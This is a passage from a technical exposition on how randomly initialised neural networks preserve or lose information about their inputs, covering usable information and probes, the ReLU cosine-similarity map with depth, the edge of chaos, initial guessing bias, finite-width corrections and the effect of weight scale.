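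Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore make the reader part of the definition. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. For each predictor *f*, measure how surprised it is on average by the true value of the property *Y*, where the surprise at a value to which it gave probability *p* is −log *p*. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$ be the lowest average surprise that any member of the family achieves when it sees the activations *Z*, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ the lowest without them. The usable information, or readable information, is the improvement:

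$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

It is never negative, because the family has to include predictors that ignore *Z*. If the family contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, the result is proportional to the share of variance the regression explains.

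With ten equally common digits, guessing without seeing the picture gives an average log loss of 3.32 bits. If the best linear probe reduces this to 0.12 bits, then 3.2 bits of information about the digit are linearly readable. Xu and colleagues prove that this quantity can be reliably estimated from samples when the family of probes is simple enough. Mutual information, by contrast, is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors.

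Readable information also behaves differently from mutual information as a signal passes through a network. Mutual information obeys the data processing inequality. If a layer computes $Z_2$ from $Z_1$ alone, then for any property *Y* of the input

$$I(Y;Z_2) \le I(Y;Z_1).$$

A layer computes $Z_2$ from $Z_1$, so a person who has $Z_1$ can do the same calculation and predict anything they could have predicted from $Z_2$. A layer therefore can't add information about the input. For the same reason, no layer holds more information about a label than the raw picture does, which some researchers have used as an objection to probing. But a layer can make a property easier to extract for a reader too limited to carry out the layer's calculation.

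Suppose the input is a pair of numbers, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property is whether they are equal. The pair determines the property, so the mutual information is one bit, but a linear classifier can extract none of it. No straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the classifier's lowest average surprise is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss.

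Two ReLU units can take the pair and compute $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $\max(0, -x_1-x_2)$. Their activations add up to 2 when the numbers are equal and to 0 when they differ, so a linear classifier can recover the whole bit. The weights don't need to be chosen this carefully. With three ReLU units, random Gaussian weights and no biases, a linear classifier can separate the two cases perfectly with probability 15/16. It fails only when the three weight vectors point in similar directions.

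This also explains why Alain and Bengio's probes did better after the random layers of an untrained network. Those layers could not add information about the digits, but they put some of the information already in the input into a form that a linear probe could use.

### Singling out a variable

A probe learns from labelled examples which combination of activations predicts a property. If it succeeds, the property can be read from the activations, but it may be no more prominent in them than thousands of other properties. In the strongest sense, a network is informative about a property only if the network itself, rather than the probe, singles it out.

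Topos Institute's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. Whether a picture contains a dog is such a summary, because many later decisions depend on it and almost none depend on the exact brightness of each hair.

One way to make this exact is to take a part *S* of the activations, such as one unit or one direction, chosen without using labels for the variable *A*. *S* singles out *A* if it determines *A* and carries no other information about the input:

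$$I(S;A) = H(A), \qquad I(S;X \mid A) = 0.$$

Trained networks meet these conditions only approximately, if at all. An untrained network is unlikely to meet them for a variable like "dog", because its weights were drawn without reference to any task. Giryes and colleagues call random networks "blind to the data labels". The architecture can still build in some abstractions. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so if the next step averages over positions, the result hardly depends on where an object is in the picture, even with random weights.

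Giryes and colleagues went further and proposed that a random ReLU layer shrinks the distance between two inputs more when the angle between them is small. Pictures of the same class tend to have small angles between them, so the layer would pull each class together before any training. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) disputes this relation between angle and shrinkage.

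The angle formula in Nachum and colleagues' paper supports the objection. When two inputs have equal length and the layer preserves length, a pair 10 degrees apart keeps 96% of its squared distance, while a pair at right angles keeps only 68%. Wide angles therefore shrink more, which is the opposite of what the proposal requires.

### Hard cases

The answer differs across the four senses even for very simple transformations of the input. The last row of the table describes a single trained unit, for contrast.

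| Activations | Input recoverable? | Geometry survives? | Readable by a linear probe? | Task variable singled out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The input, encrypted | Yes, with unlimited computing | No | No | No |
| An exact copy of the input | Yes | Exactly | Whatever was readable in the input | No |
| The input times a millionth | Yes, without noise or rounding | Exactly, after rescaling | The same, if the probe's weights can be large | No |
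| The input times a random square matrix | Yes, with probability one | Roughly, for most pairs | The same, if the probe's weights can be large | No |
| One unit that reports whether a digit is a 7 | No | No | Yes, for sevens | Yes |

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message with a known public key. The message has the same mutual information with any property as the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the cipher gets practically nothing from it. Networks can have the same problem without encryption. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that any representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information and low usable information.

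A copy of the input is as informative as possible by the first two standards, but nobody would say it understands anything. A score that a copy can match is therefore poor evidence that a network has computed anything useful.

Multiplying a network's features by a millionth makes no difference to a linear probe that can use weights a million times larger. It matters when something sets an absolute scale, such as a limit on the size of the probe's weights, noise of a fixed size, or rounding. Initial weights that are too small can shrink a deep network's features enough to cause the same problem.

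The random square matrix is the easiest case to misjudge because its output looks like noise to a person. A probe with weights *v* computes $v \cdot Wx$, which equals $(W^{\top}v) \cdot x$, and every linear classifier of the input has an exact equivalent on the scrambled version. Some properties may still be harder to find in practice. With 1,000 inputs, a random square matrix typically shrinks one direction thousands of times more than another, and a property along the shrunken direction requires very large probe weights.

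### The dispute over "scarce channels"

An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how easily these senses get mixed up. In *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, johnswentworth (2023) proposed that a randomly initialised network discards almost all information by default. The post compares such a network to a few hundred fur trappers scattered across Montana, who rarely hear from one another. Training would then have to build each channel of information piece by piece, and would do so only where distant parts of the environment share information. The network's internal summaries would come to match the abstractions in that environment. The post presented the starting hypothesis as plausible but did not defend it.

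In the comments, Erik Jenner asked whether the claim was about the mutual information between a network's input and output, with the weights held fixed. If so, a simple counterexample is a network whose layers all have the same width as the input and whose activation function never maps two values to the same output. Its random square matrices are invertible with probability one, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. Jenner wasn't sure whether ReLUs would break the argument but thought it would be strange if so much depended on that choice. They do break it for arbitrary inputs, since a square ReLU layer is never injective, but the argument still holds almost entirely for any finite set of pictures.

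Jenner suggested that an untrained network fails to pass information "in an easily usable way", and pointed to Xu and colleagues' paper for a better measure. johnswentworth agreed that this was probably basically correct for neural networks, at least on the simplest view of them, but suggested that mutual information might still work if one treated the weights as unknown.

Suppose an observer doesn't know the weights of a fully connected network, only that they are Gaussian. To this observer, the first layer's pre-activations for one picture are independent Gaussian numbers whose variance depends only on the length of the input vector. The observer learns only that length, so on this reading the original claim is nearly true. But activations for many pictures from the same network also reveal the angles between those pictures, as a random projection does. A probe's training set contains such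 activations, together with labels, so the probe can succeed without access to the weights.

In the same exchange, a commenter called MadHatter estimated the mutual information between the activations of a randomly initialised network the size of GPT-2 Small and those of the trained GPT-2. The estimate fell from 142 at the first layer to 98 at the last. It also fell as MadHatter added data. It seemed to be approaching a value above zero, but MadHatter could not tell whether that remainder was real or an approximation error. Because the estimate compares two networks, it is only indirect evidence of how much either one preserves of its input.

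MadHatter also argued that an untrained transformer is the opposite of the scattered trappers. Its attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, starts out almost uniform, so each position receives an average of everything before it. johnswentworth replied that what matters is whether changes in many different places have nearly the same effect further on, in which case there are only a few channels. When MadHatter checked two pairs of positions, many directions of change had almost no effect on the last layer, but many others had effects not much weaker than the strongest.

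Taken literally, the hypothesis is therefore wrong for fixed weights and ordinary data. Jenner's replacement is more accurate but too broad, because how easy information is to use depends on the property and the reader, and Alain and Bengio's random layers made digits easier to classify. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that before training a network has singled out hardly any of the variables its task will need.

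That narrower claim is not enough to support the post's larger argument, which depends on long-range channels being absent until training builds them. If random layers already pass a property along in readable form, finding that property deep inside a trained network doesn't show that training built a channel for it.

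## How depth makes different inputs look alike

The He rule keeps activation vectors at roughly the same length from layer to layer, but it does not preserve the angles between them. In a deep ReLU network with random weights, each layer tends to reduce the angle between two inputs' activation vectors, and after enough layers the vectors for all inputs point in almost the same direction.

### The angle after one layer

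Take two inputs of equal length separated by an angle θ, so that their cosine similarity is *c* = cos θ. A unit with Gaussian weights has one pre-activation for each input, *u* and *v*. Only the part of its weight vector that lies in the plane of the two inputs affects them. That part has a random length *r* and a direction φ that is equally likely to be any direction in the plane. Up to a common scale,

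$$u = r\cos\varphi, \qquad v = r\cos(\varphi - \theta).$$

Both are positive only when the weight direction is within 90 degrees of both inputs, which leaves a wedge of angle π − θ. Outside this wedge at least one of the two activations is zero, and so is their product. If *u* and *v* have variance 1, then $E[r^2] = 2$ and the expected product of the two activations is

$$\frac{E[r^2]}{2\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\varphi\,\cos(\varphi-\theta)\,d\varphi = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

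In a wide layer, the average of this product over all the units is close to its expected value. Each input's activations have a mean square of 1/2, and dividing by that gives the new cosine similarity:

$$f(c) = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)}{\pi}.$$

In *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Jakub and Nica (2023) trace the underlying integral to a 2009 paper by Cho and Saul. With zero biases, larger weights stretch both activation vectors equally and leave the angle between them unchanged, so the He and Xavier rules give exactly the same angles.

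Perpendicular inputs (*c* = 0) come out with a similarity of 1/π, or about 0.318. Their pre-activations are independent, but ReLU activations are never negative, so both output vectors have a positive average. The square of this average is 1/π of the mean squared activation, and that ratio is the similarity. Opposite inputs come out perpendicular, because no unit is active for both.

The map can also be written as

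$$f(c) = c + \frac{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}{\pi},$$

and the added term is positive for every angle above zero. A wide ReLU layer therefore always moves two inputs closer in angle. Applying the map repeatedly to perpendicular inputs gives the following values. The last column is an approximation for large depth *L*, derived below.

| Layers | Cosine similarity *c* | Angle | 1 − *c* | 9π²/(2*L*²) |
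| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.318 | 71° | 0.682 | – |
| 2 | 0.494 | 60° | 0.506 | – |
| 3 | 0.605 | 53° | 0.395 | – |
| 4 | 0.681 | 47° | 0.319 | – |
| 10 | 0.872 | 29° | 0.128 | 0.444 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 18° | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| 50 | 0.988 | 9° | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 5° | 0.0036 | 0.0044 |

### Why the approach is slow

Half the total change in cosine similarity happens in the first two layers, but the last few degrees take dozens. For small angles, sin θ − θ cos θ is about θ³/3 and 1 − *c* is about θ²/2. Writing θ′ for the angle after the layer, the map becomes

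$$\theta'^2 \approx \theta^2\left(1 - \frac{2\theta}{3\pi}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{\theta'} \approx \frac{1}{\theta} + \frac{1}{3\pi}.$$

Each layer adds the same amount to 1/θ. After many layers θ is close to 3π/*L*, and therefore

$$1 - c \approx \frac{9\pi^2}{2L^2}.$$

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) prove the same limit in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*. The limit is inaccurate at moderate depths because it omits the starting angle and some slowly growing corrections. It overstates the remaining difference by a factor of about 3.5 at 10 layers and by about a quarter at 100 layers.

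The pull weakens because it comes only from units that are active for one input and inactive for the other. Units active for both inputs pass on the difference between their pre-activations unchanged. Units inactive for both lose that difference, but the He rule's factor of two makes up for the loss on average. The fraction of units active for only one input is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. This fraction is half for perpendicular inputs and only 5% once the angle has fallen to 9 degrees.

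Depth also reduces the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs. A pair of inputs that starts 26 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.9) is 7.4 degrees apart after 50 layers, while one that starts perpendicular ends up 8.9 degrees apart. The pair that started closer is still closer, but detecting this takes far more precision.

### Order, chaos and the edge between them

ReLU networks are one case of a more general classification. Let the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ and the biases variance $\sigma_b^2$, and let φ′(*y*) be the slope of the activation function at pre-activation *y*. In a wide layer, the squared distance between two almost identical inputs changes by the factor

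$$\chi = \sigma_w^2 \, E[\varphi'(y)^2],$$

where *y* has the variance at which the signal settles in deep layers. Hayou and colleagues use this factor to define two phases:

- In the **ordered phase**, χ is below 1, and the cosine similarity of any two inputs approaches 1 exponentially fast.
- In the **chaotic phase**, χ is above 1, and similarities do not approach 1. Even nearly identical inputs drift apart as they pass through the layers.

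The edge of chaos is the boundary, χ = 1, where small differences neither shrink nor grow exponentially.

A ReLU has slope 1 for half of all pre-activations and slope 0 for the rest, so χ is $\sigma_w^2/2$. The edge therefore requires $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, which is the He rule's weight variance. Hayou and colleagues show that for ReLUs the edge is this single point, with zero biases. They call it a "weak" edge because the signal keeps the input's size rather than settling at one value. Kaiming He and colleagues had reached the same point by requiring only that the signal keep its size.

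With smaller weights and some random bias, a ReLU network is in the ordered phase. Larger weights make the distance between two activation vectors grow, but the vectors themselves grow at least as fast, so the angle between them still shrinks. Random biases can't prevent this, because both inputs receive the same biases. For inputs of equal length, the new similarity is a weighted average of *f*(*c*) and 1, which is never below *f*(*c*). A wide ReLU network therefore has no chaotic phase as long as its weights are independent with mean zero.

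Being on the edge still makes a considerable difference. Hayou and colleagues plotted the output of 20-layer ReLU networks across a square of two-dimensional inputs. The output was almost constant in the ordered phase but varied visibly under the He rule, which puts the network on the edge. They also proved that adding simple skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, changes only the constant in the correlation's approach to 1. The remaining gap still shrinks in proportion to 1/*L*².

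### Variance over weights and variance over inputs

The He rule preserves the variance of each pre-activation over random draws of the weights, and this variance can stay constant while different inputs to a single network converge. For example, suppose one input passes through 1,000 separately drawn ReLU networks, each with 50 layers, 1,024 units per layer and weights drawn by the He rule. The pre-activation of a given unit follows a bell curve centred on zero across these networks, and the curve is equally wide at layer 1 and layer 50.

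When 1,000 different inputs of random noise pass through a single network whose weights are drawn once, the histogram for one unit at layer 1 looks much the same as before. At layer 50, the histogram for one unit is a narrow peak far from zero. Other units have their peaks at different values, and drawing new weights moves all the peaks.

Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, split the total variance accordingly. Write $\langle y \rangle$ for a unit's mean pre-activation over inputs and $E_w$ for an average over networks. Because $E_w[y]$ is zero,

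$$\underbrace{E_w\langle y^2\rangle}_{\text{total variance}} = \underbrace{E_w\left[\langle y^2\rangle - \langle y\rangle^2\right]}_{\text{variance over inputs}} + \underbrace{E_w\left[\langle y\rangle^2\right]}_{\text{squared mean over inputs}}.$$

The square of a unit's mean over inputs equals the average product of its values on two independently chosen inputs. In a wide network, that product is the total variance multiplied by *c*, the cosine similarity between the two inputs' representations at that layer. For random-noise inputs, which are nearly perpendicular to one another, the squared mean makes up a share *c* of the total and the variance over inputs makes up 1 − *c*. By layer 50, the inputs account for about 1.2% of the variance, and a unit's typical mean is nine times its standard deviation across inputs.

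This also weakens the nonlinearity. Luther and Seung point out that most units in a deep layer are either active for almost every input, and so behave like linear units, or inactive for almost every input, and so have almost no effect.

Two untrained image networks showed a similar pattern on real data. In ALL-CNN-C, a network with nine convolutional layers, the ratio of the mean to the spread grew at every layer. It ended higher than the theory for wide, fully connected networks predicts, probably because, near its end, the network averages over all positions. In U-Net, a network for segmenting microscope images, the ratio rose until about the twelfth layer and then fell considerably. At that point, skip connections bring back early layers' activations, which still differ between inputs.

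Batch normalisation removes the decay directly by subtracting each unit's mean over a batch of inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. Luther and Seung also adjusted the starting weights and biases to give each unit zero mean and constant variance over inputs. Their convolutional networks trained faster with this initialisation than with one that kept only the total variance constant.

### Initial guessing bias

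A classifier usually has one output per class and chooses the class with the largest output. In an untrained network with two classes, if each output varies little around its own random mean, the output with the higher mean is almost always larger. The network therefore assigns almost all inputs to the same class, rather than about half to each.

Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi named this effect in *Initial Guessing Bias* (2023) and showed it by passing photographs of cats and dogs through many untrained two-layer convolutional networks. A network with tanh units, whose activations fall symmetrically between −1 and 1, and pooling that averages neighbouring activations most often split the pictures about evenly between the two classes. A network with ReLUs and max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each group, most often assigned nearly all of them to one class. The favoured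 class depends on the randomly drawn weights, so an average over many networks still gives an even split.

They measure the strength of the bias by the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{variance of an output's mean over random weights}}{\text{variance of that output over inputs}}.$$

For a wide ReLU network and random-noise inputs, this is the ratio of Luther and Seung's two parts, *c*/(1 − *c*). The share of inputs that go to one class is then Φ(√γ *Z*), where *Z* is a standard Gaussian number that differs between networks and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Typical networks become one-sided quickly:

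| Hidden layers | γ | Share of inputs in the favoured class, median network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.47 | 68% |
| 10 | 6.8 | 96% |
| 50 | 81 | More than 99.9999% |

Francazi and colleagues prove that γ grows without limit as ReLU layers are added, but that depth alone cannot start the bias. In a network with one hidden layer, the bias appears exactly when the hidden activations have a nonzero mean over the inputs. ReLUs produce a nonzero mean, and so does shifting the inputs away from zero, for example by scaling pixels to lie between 0 and 1. Max pooling can also start the bias. In experiments, the bias also appeared in residual networks and vision transformers, and it was stronger for real pictures than for noise.

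The bias limits accuracy until training removes it. On a test set with equally many cats and dogs, a network that answers "dog" for 90% of the pictures can be right about at most 60% of them. In the experiments, networks with a stronger initial bias took longer to lose it. A one-sided classifier may still contain information that is not apparent from its guesses. Those guesses come from comparing two large means, but a probe can subtract the means and use the small variation that remains.

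### When depth is comparable to width

The cosine map assumes layers wide enough for averages over units to equal their expected values. In a real layer of *n* units these averages fluctuate, and the errors accumulate with depth. For small angles, Jakub and Nica find that the logarithm of the squared sine changes on average by

$$\ln\sin^2\theta' \approx \ln\sin^2\theta - \frac{2\theta}{3\pi} - \frac{2}{n}.$$

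The middle term is the effect of an infinitely wide layer, and it gets smaller as the angle shrinks. The term 2/*n* stays constant, so in a network of fixed width the typical angle eventually falls exponentially, by a factor of about $e^{-1/n}$ per layer. The two terms are equal when θ = 3π/*n*, which the wide-network formula predicts after about *n* layers. The 2/*n* term therefore has the larger effect once a network is deeper than it is wide.

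Random variation matters sooner. The same logarithm gains a variance of about 8/*n* per layer, so the logarithm of the angle itself has a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{2L/n}$ after *L* layers. With 256 units and 30 layers, angles commonly end up 1.6 times larger or smaller than the typical value. The infinite-width formula predicts no such variation. Jakub and Nica simulated 5,000 networks of this size and could not statistically distinguish the results from their predicted distribution.

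They also used the formula to predict the final angle for 45 network designs before training. On handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, designs with smaller predicted angles tended to be less accurate after one pass through the training data. Deeper and narrower networks may be harder to train for other reasons too, so this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the angle.

Directions can converge faster in a narrow network even while its variance over inputs decays more slowly. Luther and Seung found this slower decay in simulations of 50-layer networks with between 30 and 3,000 units per layer. Variance over inputs includes differences in length as well as direction. Random fluctuations in a narrow layer stretch some inputs more than others, and a ReLU network without biases carries these differences forward because doubling its input doubles its output. The variance is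 also an average, so a few widely separated pairs can keep it high.

#### Size and similarity need different corrections

The typical signal in a narrow network also fades under the He rule, even though the average doesn't. In an extreme test, Kogler and colleagues trained leaky ReLU networks with 60 layers of only two units each to fit a polynomial. Under the He rule, the networks started out giving practically zero everywhere, and after 10,000 training steps their median error was still 3.18. Correcting the weight size, and choosing from several random draws the one whose output size was closest to 1, reduced it to 0.22. (These are medians over the best 80 of 100 runs.)

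This correction can't restore angles, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change any angles. In *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, Caesar (2026) trained ReLU networks with 96 layers of 64 units on handwritten digits. The networks reached 49% accuracy under the He rule and 48% with the correction, a difference within the margin of error. At this width the typical signal shrinks only about sevenfold over 96 layers, far less than in the two-unit networks, so the correction had little shrinkage to offset.

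#### Where the edge lies in a finite network

For tanh networks, weight size affects the angles between inputs, and the edge of chaos is a curve in the plane of weight and bias variances. Researchers disagreed about whether this curve moves at finite width. Calculations of averages over networks showed no shift at leading order, but in simulations the edge appeared at larger weights.

Caesar explains the disagreement by following the logarithm of the squared distance between two nearby inputs. It takes one random step per layer, and in a network of width *N* its average step is

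$$\ln\chi + \frac{a}{N},$$

where *a* is a negative number that depends on the activation function and the signal size. It is negative mainly because the logarithm of a fluctuating quantity is, on average, lower than the logarithm of its mean. At χ = 1, the typical distance therefore shrinks. With a bias variance of 0.05, *a* is about −1.68, and over 100 layers of 64 units the typical squared distance falls by a factor of 14.

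To keep the typical distance steady, $\sigma_w^2$ has to increase by about 8/*N*. At width 64 this raises it from 1.76 to 1.88, though in the simulations the required value was slightly higher. The mean distance over many networks, by contrast, grows at χ = 1 because of a few outliers, so its critical point moves towards smaller weights. The simulations showed the typical behaviour because they followed single networks.

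The shift also applies to the gradients used in training. Caesar proves that a randomly directed gradient travelling backwards has the same distribution of growth as a small difference travelling forwards. In simulations at width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 8% of its value at the output on the infinite-width edge, and 83% on the corrected edge.

#### How much similarity information survives

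Caesar also estimated how much the similarity of two activation vectors reveals about the similarity of the original inputs. The experiment sent 128 pairs, ranging from almost identical to perpendicular, through the same random network. It then fitted a curve predicting each pair's final similarity from its initial one, and treated the scatter around the curve as noise. This gives an estimate in bits per pair:

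| Layers | ReLU, width 128 | Linear, width 128 | ReLU, width 512 | Linear, width 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.98 | 2.35 | 2.92 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 2.02 |
| 160 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 1.15 |

The linear networks have no activation function, so they lose information only through the random fluctuations of finite-width layers. ReLU networks lose more because they also squeeze all similarities into a narrow range near 1, where the same amount of scatter obscures more of the differences between them. The estimate covers only similarity between pairs, not what a probe could recover about each input.

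### Ways to keep inputs apart

Perpendicular inputs become similar because ReLU activations share a positive mean, so an obvious remedy is to remove that mean. If pre-activations have variance 1, a ReLU's mean activation is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. Subtracting this constant from every activation changes the cosine map to

$$g(c) = \frac{f(c) - 1/\pi}{1 - 1/\pi}.$$

The weight variance must also increase, to about 2.93/*n*, because the shifted activations have a smaller mean square. Perpendicular inputs now stay perpendicular.

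In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) prove a more general result for wide networks with zero biases and weights scaled to preserve the signal's size. For a nonlinear activation function, the similarity of two inputs that are not multiples of each other decays exponentially to zero with depth if and only if the function's average output is zero for inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Tanh and the shifted ReLU meet this condition.

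The proof expands the activation function in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the bell curve. The cosine map then becomes a power series,

$$C(c) = p_0 + p_1 c + p_2 c^2 + \cdots,$$

whose coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. The constant term $p_0$ is the share of the mean square that comes from the function's mean. For the ordinary ReLU it is 1/π. If $p_0$ is zero, then *C*(0) = 0 and perpendicular inputs stay perpendicular. Any nonlinearity adds higher powers of *c*, which pull other similarities towards zero.

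Dunbar and Aaronson wanted this behaviour because they were looking for random networks that give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as test cases for a conjecture that rare properties of random circuits have short, checkable explanations. The behaviour is less helpful for preserving information about similarity. The slope of *g* at *c* = 1 is 1.47, so the shifted ReLU puts the network in the chaotic phase. Two inputs with a similarity of 0.9 have a similarity of 0.66 after five layers, 0.30 after ten and 0.02 after twenty, so near-duplicates end up looking as unrelated as any other pair.

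Anti-correlated weights have the same effect without changing the activation function. Suppose a program draws a unit's *n* incoming weights independently and then subtracts their average, so that they add up to zero. Any two of them now have a correlation of −1/(*n* − 1). The unit's pre-activation satisfies

$$\sum_j w_j x_j = \sum_j w_j (x_j - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation in the previous layer. The shared mean cancels, and a wide layer of such units follows the map *g*. Subtracting only part of the average gives a weaker version. If the correlations are half as strong, every pair moves towards an angle of about 43 degrees, whether it started nearly identical or perpendicular.

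Dunbar and Aaronson prove that in their setting, with any given activation function other than a straight line, all pairs of inputs approach the same similarity, somewhere from 0 to 1, unless they started exactly parallel or opposite. This value is 1 for the ReLU and 0 for the shifted ReLU. Choosing a different function can change the value or slow the approach, but wide networks of this kind still lose the original similarities with enough depth.

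The approach can be made very slow by using a function that is almost a straight line. For a leaky ReLU with slope α, the map is

$$f_\alpha(c) = c + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1+\alpha^2} \cdot \frac{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

With a slope of 0.74, the pull is 23 times weaker than in an ordinary ReLU layer, so 96 layers bring inputs together about as much as four ReLU layers do. Caesar used this slope in the 96-layer networks that had reached 49% accuracy with ordinary ReLUs. At a low learning rate, all 100 networks trained successfully, with an average accuracy of 91%. At a higher rate, 21 diverged and the others averaged 92.5%. None of these networks had the skip connections or normalisation layers that deep ReLU networks normally use, so the gain in a typical network is probably smaller.

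## When the size of the weights matters for information

Switching between the He and Xavier rules doesn't change the angles between different inputs' activations at any layer of a ReLU network without biases. Neither does multiplying the weights by any other positive factor *k*, because max(0, *ky*) equals *k* max(0, *y*). Multiplying all the weights by *k* multiplies the first layer's activations by *k*. The second layer's activations are multiplied by *k*², because both its weights and its inputs are scaled by *k*. After *L* layers, the output is multiplied by $k^L$.

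In a ReLU network with zero biases, multiplying every weight by a positive constant $k$ multiplies the activations at layer *l* by $k^l$ and changes nothing else. Cosine similarities stay the same, the largest output still belongs to the same class, and dividing a linear probe's weights by $k^l$ restores its old predictions. The factor can also differ from layer to layer. The fixed standard deviation of 0.01 that stalled the early VGG networks therefore lost no information about the pictures, provided the biases were zero and the arithmetic exact. The He rule helps training, but it doesn't affect what an unrestricted reader can extract unless something else in the system has a fixed size.

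### Rounding, noise and penalised probes

Computers store activations with a fixed number of significant digits, so a signal can shrink without losing accuracy until it nears the smallest number the format can hold. In the 16-bit format float16, accuracy starts to fall below about 0.00006, and numbers below about 0.00000003 become zero. Under the Xavier rule, a signal of size 1 reaches the first limit after 28 ReLU layers and the second after 50. With the fixed value of 0.01 in the 576-input layers from the earlier example, typical activations become zero after ten layers. If the weights are twice as large as the He rule's, the signal exceeds the format's maximum of 65,504 after 16 layers. The 32-bit format has a much wider range, and the Xavier signal stays within it for about 250 layers.

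Noise of a fixed size has a similar effect. Suppose someone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the activations of the tenth layer. Under the He rule, the signal's mean square is 10,000 times the noise's. Under the Xavier rule, the signal's mean square is about 1,000 times smaller, so the ratio falls to about 10.

Larger weights don't help against noise that grows with the signal. Dropout, a training technique, adds noise of this kind by setting randomly chosen activations to zero and enlarging the others to compensate. In *Dropout Universality*, Fernandez Sarmiento (2026) worked out how it changes the similarity between inputs in wide random networks. In a ReLU network without biases that keeps each activation with probability ρ, each layer changes a similarity of *c* to ρ*f*(*c*), where *f* is the cosine map from the previous section. This formula doesn't depend on the weight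 variance. With ρ = 0.9, all pairs of inputs approach a similarity of about 0.63, and so do two passes of the same input. The remaining difference from that value shrinks by about a third at each layer, so the original similarities fade exponentially even under the He rule. Researchers normally switch dropout off before recording activations, which prevents this loss.

A probe can also be sensitive to the scale of the activations. Many probes minimise their prediction error plus a penalty λ‖*v*‖² on their weights *v*, to reduce overfitting. If the activations are multiplied by *s* < 1, the probe needs weights 1/*s* times as large to make the same predictions, and the penalty becomes 1/*s*² times as large. A given λ therefore acts 1,024 times more strongly after ten Xavier layers than after ten He layers. At the same λ, a probe would then read less information from the Xavier network than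 from the He network, although their activations differ only by a constant factor. Rescaling each unit's activations to a standard deviation of 1 before training the probe removes this difference.

### Activation functions that depend on scale

The rescaling argument fails for tanh, which is nearly a straight line for small inputs and levels off at −1 and 1 for large ones. With very large weights, almost every unit outputs −1 or 1, so its output shows only which side of a random plane the input lies on. Two inputs separated by an angle θ are on opposite sides of the plane for a fraction θ/π of the units, so their new cosine similarity is 1 − 2θ/π. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 falls to 0.71 after one layer, 0.14 after five and 0.015 after ten.

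Without biases, very small weights keep tanh nearly linear, so the layers act as a series of random projections that preserve angles well while the signal fades. If random biases are added, they soon outweigh the fading signal, and all inputs end up looking alike. *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2018) showed this with tanh networks that had ten layers of 100 units, a weight variance of 1/*n* and a bias variance of 1. The output was almost constant across a plane of inputs.

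A steady signal size is therefore no guarantee of steady distances. Software libraries extend the He rule to other functions with a "gain", whose square replaces the 2 in 2/*n*. PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019), the documentation for a widely used library's initialisation functions, lists a gain of 5/3 for tanh. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ben-Shabat and colleagues (2025), in *VI3NR*, point out that such a number is not well defined. For pre-activations *z* with variance $\sigma_p^2$, the gain that keeps this variance constant satisfies

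$$\text{gain}^2 = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{E[f(z)^2]}.$$

For a ReLU, the right-hand side is 2 at any signal size. For tanh, it is close to 1 for small signals and about 2.5 at a variance of 1. PyTorch's tanh gain of 5/3, which is about 2.8 when squared, corresponds to a variance of roughly 1.2. In a wide tanh network with zero biases, the signal variance settles at that value, but the network is then in the chaotic phase. The squared distance between the signals from two nearly identical inputs grows by about 20% per layer.

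The He variance can also be too small. Hayou and colleagues calculated the edge of chaos for Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU. With a bias standard deviation of 0.2, it lies at a weight variance of about 2.95/*n*, so the He variance of 2/*n* puts the network in the ordered phase.

### PyTorch's default and its biases

Biases make scale matter even in a ReLU network. The rescaling argument would still work if the biases in layer *l* grew by $k^l$ along with the signal, but if they keep their size, larger or smaller weights change the balance between input and bias. With weight variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ and bias variance $\sigma_b^2$, the pre-activation variance *q* follows

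$$q_l = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\, q_{l-1} + \sigma_b^2.$$

The first term carries the input's contribution forward, and the second adds the same random offsets for every input.

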